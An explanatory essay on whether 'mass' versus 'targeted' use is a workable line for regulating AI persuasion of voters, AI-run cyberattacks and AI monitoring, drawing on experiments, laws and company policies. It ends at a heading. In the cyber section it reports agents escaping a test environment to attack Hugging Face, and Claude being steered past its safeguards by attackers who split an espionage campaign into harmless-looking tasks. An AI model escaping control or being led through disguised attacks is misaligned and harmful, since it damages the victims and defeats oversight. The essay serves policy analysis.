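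Opinions on policy are easier to move than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether chatbots could influence choices between candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its case to their stated preferences. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice.

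The effect was larger on people who initially favored the other candidate. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved potential Harris voters by 2.3. In Canada, a week before the 2025 election, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the US, but it fell by more than half when the model could not refer to facts.

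A shift on the scale does not necessarily change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 23 will almost certainly vote the same way as before. Participants also knew, according to Nature Asia, that the AI would try to persuade them. They had agreed to listen, unlike most people who receive a campaign text.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare on issues the debaters had chosen. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

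The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had been coached for eight hours. A company could therefore remove much of its model's superhuman skill by slowing it down and shortening its answers. But the slower model would still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and a campaign could run a million copies of it.

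In the last of these experiments, 18 professional fundraisers competed with an AI for real donations to Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Donations are closer to real life than ratings on an opinion scale, but the donors were paid participants giving from a bonus they had just received. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

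The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was undetectable. A campaign that wanted a lasting change would have to keep talking to people, which makes continued access to them more important.

Evidence from live campaigns is thin. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI texting, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, but it does not show whether the texts persuade anyone. The best-known covert test took place on Reddit, where researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a forum whose members invite others to change their minds. The researchers' draft reported that the AI changed minds several times as often as human commenters did,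 with only a small gap between personalised and generic replies. They dropped plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent from the forum's members, who are also unusually open to counterarguments because they ask for them.

### A million voters or one official

A campaign's total effect depends on the number of conversations and the average effect of each. Personal information increases the average effect by roughly 5% in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, and replacing a champion debater with an AI increases it by a little over half. The number of conversations can grow by far more. A million conversations at 14 minutes each, the median length in the 2026 study of attitudes, would take one canvasser about 117 years of full-time work.

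Suppose a campaign's chatbot has a real conversation with each of a million voters just before an election, and one in a hundred switches to the campaign's candidate as a result. This rate is hypothetical, set below the 2 to 3 points in the American experiment because most people who shift slightly don't change their vote. Each of the 10,000 switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close state.

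The campaign's main difficulty is getting a million people to talk to the AI. If it texts a million voters and only one in twenty engages, it has 50,000 conversations and moves the margin by 1,000 votes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital messages varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, and that people outside a paid survey may not sit through a long political chat. Warnings may reduce the effect further. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 46% in two American experiments with about 3,200 participants in total.

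Companies that run popular chatbots can reach people more easily because users come to them. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on the day of the election. Users were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races, than in prominent ones. A company that biased its chatbot's answers could reach these voters without contacting them first.

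Now suppose one election official must decide whether to reject a batch of postal ballots that favours a candidate by 20,000 votes. If one conversation with an AI system makes a wrongful rejection 10 percentage points more likely, the expected change in the margin is 2,000 votes. The million conversations with voters moved the margin by 0.02 votes each, so the conversation with the official has 100,000 times the effect of one with a voter. A cap of 10,000 conversations would almost eliminate the effect on voters but would not prevent the conversation with the official.

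The experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade an official to break the law. They measured average effects on members of the public, most of whom had no stake in the answer. An official has colleagues and lawyers, and usually knows the subject better. Knowledge seems to offer only modest protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. But an average effect of ten points on an opinion scale does not mean that a particular person will commit a crime.

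On balance, the evidence suggests that reach and choice of audience matter most when the aim is to shift an election. Skill also matters, and tailoring the words matters least. Reach hardly matters when the aim is to influence a single important decision.

### Many speakers, few listeners

Reach normally means the number of people who receive a message, but an operation can also increase the number of people who appear to send it. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn about this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026). They describe groups of AI accounts that keep stable identities, remember earlier exchanges, coordinate their work and adjust to how people respond. A few operators could use them to make an unpopular view look widespread. The article describes this risk but does not measure how many people such accounts would convince.

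An automated persuasion operation can be both mass and targeted. Suppose 300 invented residents write to one town councillor about a planning application, each with a different story. The operation is targeted by audience, because only one person receives the messages, and mass by the number of speakers. The harm is that the councillor thinks 300 local people care when perhaps none do, even if each letter's arguments are reasonable and accurate. Counting recipients would not detect this harm.

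Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have already used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

### How the rules word the limit

American election law comes closest to using a simple count. A "mass mailing" is more than 500 identical or substantially similar pieces of mail within 30 days, and a "telephone bank" is more than 500 such calls in the same period. These counts help determine when a communication must carry a notice of who paid for it, but they don't prohibit anything. A broadcast, cable or satellite message that mentions a federal candidate shortly before an election can trigger a duty to report the spending if it can reach at least 50,000 people.

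The requirement that letters be "substantially similar" is the weak point when the rule is applied to AI. Under the regulations, letters from one template still count together if they vary only in immaterial ways, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. That was sensible for mail merge, but a language model can write a million letters with different arguments, examples and structure, and a campaign's lawyer could argue that no two are substantially similar. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the rules, might answer that a shared prompt counts as a template. That reading would be reasonable, but the regulation was not written with it in mind.

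The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025, restricts the use of personal data to show an advertisement only to particular people or to exclude them. Online, an advertiser may do this only with data collected from the person concerned and with that person's explicit, separate consent to political use. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions, is banned even with consent. The rule has no minimum audience, so it can apply to an advertisement for one person. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply.

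This rule mainly concerns who receives an advertisement. It fits less well when a party invites everyone to use a chatbot that adapts its arguments to information each voter types in. A regulator could still object that the chatbot exploits voters' political opinions, but the party could reply that it did not choose an audience.

The EU's AI Act regulates the method of influence. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if this leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers harm to one person or a group, so regulators don't have to count how many people were targeted, but it fits the experimental evidence awkwardly. The most persuasive models mostly gave people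 information, some of it wrong. Presenting many facts honestly does not obviously impair anyone's decision, and a developer whose model makes mistakes can deny that the deception was purposeful.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of these texts that names both kinds of audience. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk that a model enables harmful manipulation of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This wording covers both the million voters and the election official. The code can more easily be broad because it requires signatories to assess and reduce a risk and does not make any particular message illegal. It is voluntary, and it does not specify how large a population must be.

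Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, in September 2025. The threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". "Scale" describes the harm, so a few conversations could meet the threshold if the consequences were grave. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, and left it mainly to usage rules.

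A capability threshold is hard to apply to persuasion because the ability to gather relevant facts quickly and explain them clearly makes a model both persuasive and useful. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested four models with 12,988 participants, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned political position in every conversation. Refusing such requests would have stopped the persuasion, but it would also stop a student from getting the best case against the minimum wage.

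The table shows how each rule would apply to the two examples. The answers are interpretations of the rules' wording, since courts and regulators have settled few of these questions.

| Rule | A million tailored chats with voters | One persuasive chat with an official |
|---|---|---|
| US count for mass mailings | Not covered, because chats are not mail | Not covered |
| US count for broadcasts | Not covered, because chats are not broadcasts | Not covered |
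| EU political advertising regulation | Covered if the campaign uses personal data to choose voters | Covered only if it counts as online political advertising |
| AI Act | Covered if manipulative or deceptive and significantly harmful | The same |
| EU code of practice | Covered as a risk to assess | Covered as a risk to assess |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Relevant if the harm is severe | Relevant if the harm is severe |

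### Anthropic's change from targeting to deception

Anthropic has tried both targeting and deception as tests. Its policy from September 2025 prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The version that took effect on November 12, 2026, dropped that ban. A campaign may now use Claude to write different messages for different voters based on their profiles, as long as it follows the rest of the policy.

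The rest is largely about deception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits fake personas, false political information, hidden sponsorship, and bots that claim to be human. It also prohibits automated messages to voters or public officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". This last rule sets no number for "at scale", but the threshold matters less than it appears to because other clauses forbid misleading even one person about whether they are talking to a human. The 300 invented residents would also break the policy, which forbids fake accounts that mislead people about how widely a view is held.

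There is a good case for this change. In the largest experiment, tailoring messages made them only slightly more persuasive, and campaigns have always said different things to farmers and students. A ban on all personalised targeting would stop a candidate from sending bus passengers a truthful message about buses but would allow a generic lie sent to the whole country. Deception is also wrong at any scale, so a rule against it would not need to define how many voters count as "mass".

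The objection is that targeting can be invasive without being deceptive. When Anthropic introduced the ban in August 2025, it said its approach would prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive". A campaign could buy data, infer which voters have a disabled child, and send each of them an accurate, clearly labelled AI message about cuts to care. Many parents would still want to know how the campaign found out, and might reasonably feel that it had no business using the information. Their complaint is about privacy and would stand even if the message persuaded nobody, so the small effect of personalisation in experiments does not answer it.

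Other parts of the policy give these parents some protection, since customers may not collect health data without permission or use manipulative techniques that impair decisions. But a campaign could say that it had only inferred the disability from lawfully purchased shopping records, and that a true message about care does not impair anyone's judgment. The old ban would have prohibited the message regardless of either argument. A narrower rule could have kept most of the ban's benefit by forbidding political messages based on sensitive data, as the EU does, while allowing the message about buses.

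An AI can also persuade people while being honest about what it is doing. Participants in the *Nature* experiment knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, and it still did. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels on AI-written messages did not make them less persuasive. The short warning reduced the effect by about half. The richest campaign could therefore still shift a close election with a disclosed, mostly accurate chatbot, and a rule against deception would not prevent this. Some people will see that as ordinary political advantage, since rich campaigns already buy more advertising. Anyone who thinks one side should not have the equivalent of a million debaters would need a rule that limits spending or reach instead.

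It is too early to know how the new policy works, because it took effect nine days after the midterms. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that, under the old policy, requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002% of a sample of 250,000 conversations, or five at most. The figure is mildly reassuring about people who use the consumer app. It is much weaker evidence about campaign texting, since a company that builds a voter bot would normally connect to the model through a developer account, and one such account can write to more voters than the users behind those five conversations combined.

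## Does the distinction fit cyber operations?

A limit on scale should be easier to apply to hacking than to persuasion, because investigators can often list the computers an attacker entered, but nobody can list the people a chatbot persuaded. American and European criminal law already punishes some attacks more heavily when they affect many systems. But a rule has to specify what it counts, because an attack that is enormous by one measure can be tiny by another.

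### Systems entered, systems harmed and people affected

People who call a hacking operation "mass" may mean that the attackers entered many systems, harmed many systems, or harmed systems that many people depended on. These counts differed widely in two older operations.

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and it targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) found that the attackers wrote it mainly to reprogram one industrial control system or a set of similar ones. The plant's systems had no internet connection, so the attackers first infected five Iranian organisations with close links to the nuclear programme. Design flaws then let the worm spread from one of these organisations to many computers in Iran and abroad, according to *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*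 (Virus Bulletin, 2014). By the end of September 2010 it had infected more than 100,000 computers (*Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites*, MCPmag, 2011). Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* traces all of these infections to ten machines.

The security writer Bruce Schneier explains that the worm did nothing on ordinary Windows computers except spread, because its target was a particular Siemens controller. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, roughly 11% of those installed.

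On June 27, 2017, attackers targeted Ukraine by sending the NotPetya malware through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. American prosecutors later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence officers. Many businesses in Ukraine, including the local offices of foreign companies, used M.E.Doc to file their taxes. Once inside a company's network, NotPetya spread by itself and made data unrecoverable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to patient records. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

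The table compares these two operations with a hypothetical attack on one power company.

| Operation | Systems entered | Systems harmed | People who depended on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | More than 100,000 computers | About 1,000 centrifuges at one plant | Few outside Iran's nuclear programme |
| NotPetya | Tens of thousands of computers at Maersk alone | Most of those it entered | Customers, patients and workers in many countries |
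| Attack on one power company | A few control computers | The local grid | Perhaps millions |

The surveillance definitions would classify Stuxnet in opposite ways. Its code contained a very precise selector, so it resembles targeted collection as PPD-28 defines it. But nearly all the computers it entered belonged to bystanders, so it would count as bulk under the National Research Council's definition.

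The number of people who depend on the harmed systems is probably closest to what the public fears. It is also the hardest to count, because an attacker who breaks into a server may not know that a hospital relies on it.

### Thirty chosen targets

The first well-documented espionage campaign run mostly by AI was small by most of these counts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a few successful intrusions.

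Human operators entered each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, this took one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting stolen data and sorting it by intelligence value, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

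Even at the longest of these review times, thirty targets would have taken an operator 15 hours, so staff time did not limit the campaign to thirty.

It still makes sense to call the campaign targeted. People chose all thirty victims, presumably for their intelligence value, and thirty is not many. Using one AI system against all of them doesn't change that, although the same method also works on far longer lists of targets.

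### From thirty to a thousand

Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. A security researcher watched the attacks in autumn 2026 through a control system the hacker had accidentally left exposed. The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. In about three weeks they tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. The models cost roughly $5,000, or $50 for each success.

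A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours of probing. A hundred of them would take one person more than a year of full-time work, not counting failed attempts. In one case the agents found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched for related systems and got in through a control panel. The attacks were both individually tailored and carried out at scale, since the hacker chose a category of victim and the agents worked out a different attack for each site.

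The damage is much less certain than the number of break-ins. Reuters, whose story Claims Journal carried, could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support material.

Other attackers target whoever runs software with a particular flaw. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google had not widely observed fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. By November, Google had identified what it believes is the first attack with no human involved at any stage, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The system studied security fixes for widely used software, inferred the flaws behind them, and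 attacked sites automatically. The stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in September AI agents had compromised 395 organisations through flaws in the printing software PaperCut.

An attacker can also reach many organisations by targeting one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker used Claude in a breach that exposed thousands of a different provider's customer organisations. Counting only the companies that the attackers broke into would give a total of one in each case.

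The reverse happened in July 2026, when many agents attacked a single company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Like the 300 invented residents writing to one councillor, this attack was mass only in the number of participants.

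A cap of 100 targets would have stopped most of the attacks on the online shops but not the 2025 espionage campaign, which reached government agencies and may well have done more harm.

### Ten computers in a year

The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already contains a numerical threshold of this kind. Someone who intentionally damages computers without authorisation normally faces up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if, within a year, the damage affects ten or more "protected computers", a term that covers almost any computer connected to the internet.

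A prosecutor doesn't need to show that an attack reached ten machines if it caused one of several other harms, including losses of at least $5,000, physical injury, interference with medical care, or a threat to public health or safety. The ten-machine threshold therefore matters mostly for attacks that hit several machines but did little provable harm to each.

"Damage" in the statute means impairing data or a system. A spy who copies files from 500 computers and leaves everything working may have damaged none of them. Other parts of the statute punish unauthorised access even to one computer, so the spy would still be committing a crime.

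This makes the threshold different from a cap on mass use. A hacker who stops at nine computers may get a lighter sentence but has still broken the law, and so gains less by staying just below the number. It also matters less whether Congress chose exactly the right figure.

However, AI makes the statute's threshold of ten damaged computers a year a poor measure of seriousness. The agents in the PaperCut campaign breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and damaging one computer at each would exceed that threshold. Ten victims suggested a determined criminal when a person had to break into each machine, but now they may show only that someone left a program running.

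The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to set a maximum sentence of at least three years for certain attacks that affect "a significant number" of systems, if the attacker used a tool designed mainly for such attacks. It does not define "significant". The maximum must be at least five years if the attack causes serious damage or hits a critical infrastructure system, even a single one. In effect, the directive treats an attack on one power station as worse than an attack on many ordinary computers, which seems right.

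The directive's preamble also describes how criminals use "targeted cyber attacks" to infect a significant number of computers and control them remotely as a botnet. EU legislators evidently thought an attack could be both targeted and large.

### One warrant for thousands of computers

Governments hack at scale too, and American courts have had to decide whether one warrant can cover thousands of computers. In February 2015 the FBI seized the server of Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse. Its users connected through Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses. The FBI kept the site running in Virginia for about two weeks and got a single warrant to send code to the computer of anyone who logged in. The code made each computer send back its real address. It reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries, and the FBI later counted at least 350 arrests in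 the United States.

When the Playpen warrant was issued, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally allowed magistrate judges to authorise searches only within their own districts. Many courts held that the warrant exceeded this power, but appeals courts allowed the evidence, mostly because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith.

An amendment to Rule 41 took effect on December 1, 2016. A judge in a district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can now authorise remote searches outside that district in two situations. The first is when the suspect has used technology to hide where the computer or data is, as Playpen's users had. The second is when hackers have damaged protected computers in five or more of the 94 federal districts.

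In the second situation, a scale threshold expands government power instead of limiting it. The threshold exists because investigators of a large botnet would otherwise need separate warrants from judges across the country. But the computers they search belong to the hackers' victims. In April 2021 the FBI used a single warrant of this kind to delete backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. It didn't tell the owners first, though most of them were probably better off.

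The number of people a search covers is a poor guide to whether it is justified. In the Playpen case, the FBI searched thousands of computers, but each user had logged in to a hidden site with an obvious criminal purpose. The police in *Chatrie* examined only 19 people at first, and had no reason to suspect any particular one of them.

### What AI rules count

Rules for AI companies concern what a model might let someone do, so they cannot be based only on the number of victims. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems, but it sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale". An attack on one power company would presumably qualify because of its effects, but theft from one small political party might not. The code's clause on manipulation is clearer because it lists high-stakes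 decision-makers separately from large populations.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can meet it by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing the model.

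A limit on a system's ability to coordinate a whole attack unaided fits tailored hacking better than a cap on victims, because a system that can run one such attack can usually run a thousand. Evidence from misuse also suggests that coordination is the right thing to look for. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

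The threshold determines when OpenAI must add safeguards but not whom they should stop. It doesn't separate attackers from defenders, because both need to find vulnerabilities.

### Counting the harm instead

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. It requires large developers to publish how they assess the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

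A threshold based on harm would cover an attack on one power company, which a threshold based on the number of targets would miss. It would also cover a breach of one software supplier if enough customers were harmed. NotPetya caused damage of about ten times the $1 billion threshold. Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers but almost certainly would not have reached it.

But SB 53's definition also requires that the model carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, unless the incident falls under another part of the definition, such as a model evading its developer's control. The attack Google reported in November appears to meet this condition. The 2025 espionage campaign probably doesn't, since people approved each major step, even if they spent only a few minutes on it. Two attacks could therefore cause the same $2 billion of damage, and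 the definition could exclude one of them because its attacker approved the model's major steps.

The phrase "single incident" is also ambiguous. Suppose an AI system breaks into 100 companies in a month and costs each of them $20 million. The total is $2 billion, but if each break-in is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. A regulator could reasonably argue that one system carrying out one instruction is one incident, but a developer would have an incentive to count each break-in separately.

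The main drawback of counting harm is that nobody knows the total until the harm has happened, and there may be nothing to count if defenders stop the attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to use a previously unknown software flaw in a wide-scale attack, with an exploit that Google believes AI helped develop. Google found it first and may have prevented the attack, but the attacker could have been as dangerous as any who succeeded.

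SB 53 partly avoids this problem because developers must assess the risk of such harm in advance. But no experiment can show directly that a model would cause $1 billion in damage. Developers have to test what the model can do and then estimate what attackers would do with it, so they still need something like OpenAI's capability threshold. The dollar figure defines how severe the harm must be but doesn't specify which test result should stop a release.

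A state can also act before anything reaches those figures. California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Scale still matters under the public-nuisance law, which defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons", but a court can judge what is considerable in each case.

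### Defenders work at scale too

A ban on mass cyber operations would stop much useful work. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, scans almost the entire public internet every day and warns the owners of exposed systems. Software companies search millions of lines of code for flaws and send the fixes to every customer. If this work were limited to a few chosen systems, attackers would exploit the flaws left in the others.

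The need for speed makes this worse. PHP, a language used to build websites, received fixes for two flaws on October 21, 2026. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, although most did not work. Otto also reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. A defender who patches systems one at a time will probably reach many of them too late.

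Attack and defence can look identical until someone uses the result. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 rewards for reporting flaws to companies he had also broken into and extorted.

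Permission is a better test than scale, since a security firm can check 10,000 computers at their owners' request without doing anything wrong, but breaking into even one without permission is an offence. An AI company could require customers to prove they control a website before its model attacks it, for example by publishing a code there. Proving control would be harder for a large organisation with forgotten systems, or for a researcher who finds a flaw in a stranger's server. Researchers can study open-source software on their own machines without anyone's permission, but the flaws they find could be used to attack everyone who uses it.

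### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies have mostly responded by limiting who may use the strongest cyber capabilities rather than how many systems those users may examine. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public when it announced the model in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws on a large scale.

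OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is open to more people. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. Verified users get fewer refusals on security work, but OpenAI still forbids them from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without authorisation.

These schemes allow mass defence without allowing mass attack, which a limit on scale could not do. However, they favour organisations that the company already knows. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face came under attack in July, a closed model's security guardrails led it to refuse to help. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A small hospital would be even less likely to have arranged access before an attack.

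Restricting access also makes approved accounts worth stealing. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking attacker tried to get an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting one successful method slightly for each, but he never obtained it. Attackers have had more success stealing ordinary customers' access keys, which let them run attacks at the customer's expense and under the customer's name.

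The schemes do not cover open models, which anyone can download and run without an account. The hacker who attacked the 1,200 online shops appears to have combined Claude Code with open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If Anthropic had closed his account, he could have continued with DeepSeek's models alone, perhaps with fewer successes.

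## Does the distinction fit monitoring by AI agents?

The distinction between bulk and targeted collection comes from surveillance law, so it should fit monitoring by AI better than it fits persuasion or hacking. It still works fairly well for gathering data, but less well once a language model reads the data, because the old definitions assume that software sorts messages and people read them.

### What a language model adds to a search

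Selectors such as search terms are a crude way to find relevant messages. A search for "protest" returns a tourist's complaint that a protest blocked the road, but misses a message that says "see you all in the square on Saturday". A language model can read both messages and judge which writer plans to demonstrate. It can read every message this closely, while analysts had time to do so for very few.

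A model can also infer things that nobody recorded. Someone who complains about a particular tram line and the parking at a particular hospital reveals their city and perhaps their employer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models inferred people's location, occupation and income from their posts. Details like these, as well as writing style, can link two accounts that one person runs under different names.

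The biggest change is in the questions an official can ask. A conventional database can list everyone who called a certain number, but it can list likely protesters only if somebody has already recorded who they are. A language model can produce such a list from what people wrote, though the list may be wrong.

### Naming 100,000 people

Lermen's team tested whether AI could find the real names behind online accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web and tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. This cost $1 to $4 per person and took minutes, where a human investigator might take hours.

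At those prices, an attempt to identify 100,000 people would cost $100,000 to $400,000. With the same success rate, it would produce about 67,000 correct names and 7,400 wrong ones. If human investigators spent three hours on each account at $50 an hour, the work would cost $15 million and take 150 people a year.

The real success rate would probably be lower, because people who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying to hide. If the agent could name only one person in ten, each correct name would cost $10 to $40, which is still cheap.

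The team also matched people between two sets of accounts. A model summarised each account, software picked the most similar candidates, and a stronger model compared them and gave an answer only if its confidence was high enough. The table shows the results of both methods.

| Test | Searched among | Share of people correctly matched | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks for 338 Hacker News users | The open web | 67% | 90% |
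| Agent looks for 33 scientists from interviews with their names removed | The open web | 27% | 82% |
| Matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Matching Reddit users' film reviews in one forum to their reviews in others | 9,781 accounts | 3% | 99% |
| Matching 5,000 Reddit users' older posts to their newer ones | 10,000 accounts | About a third | 99% |

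An older matching method, which researchers developed to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at the same accuracy. People who write more are much easier to identify. When the film test required only 90% of answers to be correct, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

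In the last test, a model ranked all the proposed matches by repeatedly comparing two of them and judging which was more plausible. Lermen and colleagues note that an attacker with a single victim can't do this, because there are no other matches to rank against. Mass use can therefore be more accurate for each person than targeted use.

### A search that produces its targets

Investigators normally start with a suspect and then look for data. An official with a language model can start with the data and ask who in it is likely to protest next month. Nobody on the resulting list was a target beforehand. The police in *Chatrie* also searched before they had a suspect, but they were investigating a robbery that had already happened, while the official is trying to predict a lawful act.

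The older definitions give odd answers here. Under PPD-28, the official's question could count as a discriminant because it determines which records the agency keeps, and that would make the collection targeted. Under the National Research Council's definition, the answer depends on when someone counts the bystanders. Before the search, almost everyone in the database is a bystander. If the agency then keeps only the records of the 500 people the model named, and adds those people to its target list, no bystanders remain. Counting everyone whose data the model read would be more sensible.

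Governments already run searches of this kind. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was starting an AI-assisted review of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and planned to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The government had every student's name beforehand, so each review concerned an identified person, but it presumably had no reason to suspect most of them. This closely resembles the hypothetical program that writes a file on every voter.

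Searches for something rare also produce many false targets. Suppose 1,000 people out of 100,000 will attend a protest, and a model is right about 90% of those who will go and 90% of those who won't. It flags 900 protesters and 9,900 people who will stay at home, so more than nine in ten of its targets are mistakes. A government that wants to frighten people may not mind these mistakes. A system can avoid making so many by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, 90% of their system's answers could still be correct, but it would find only about 9% of the matches.

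### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

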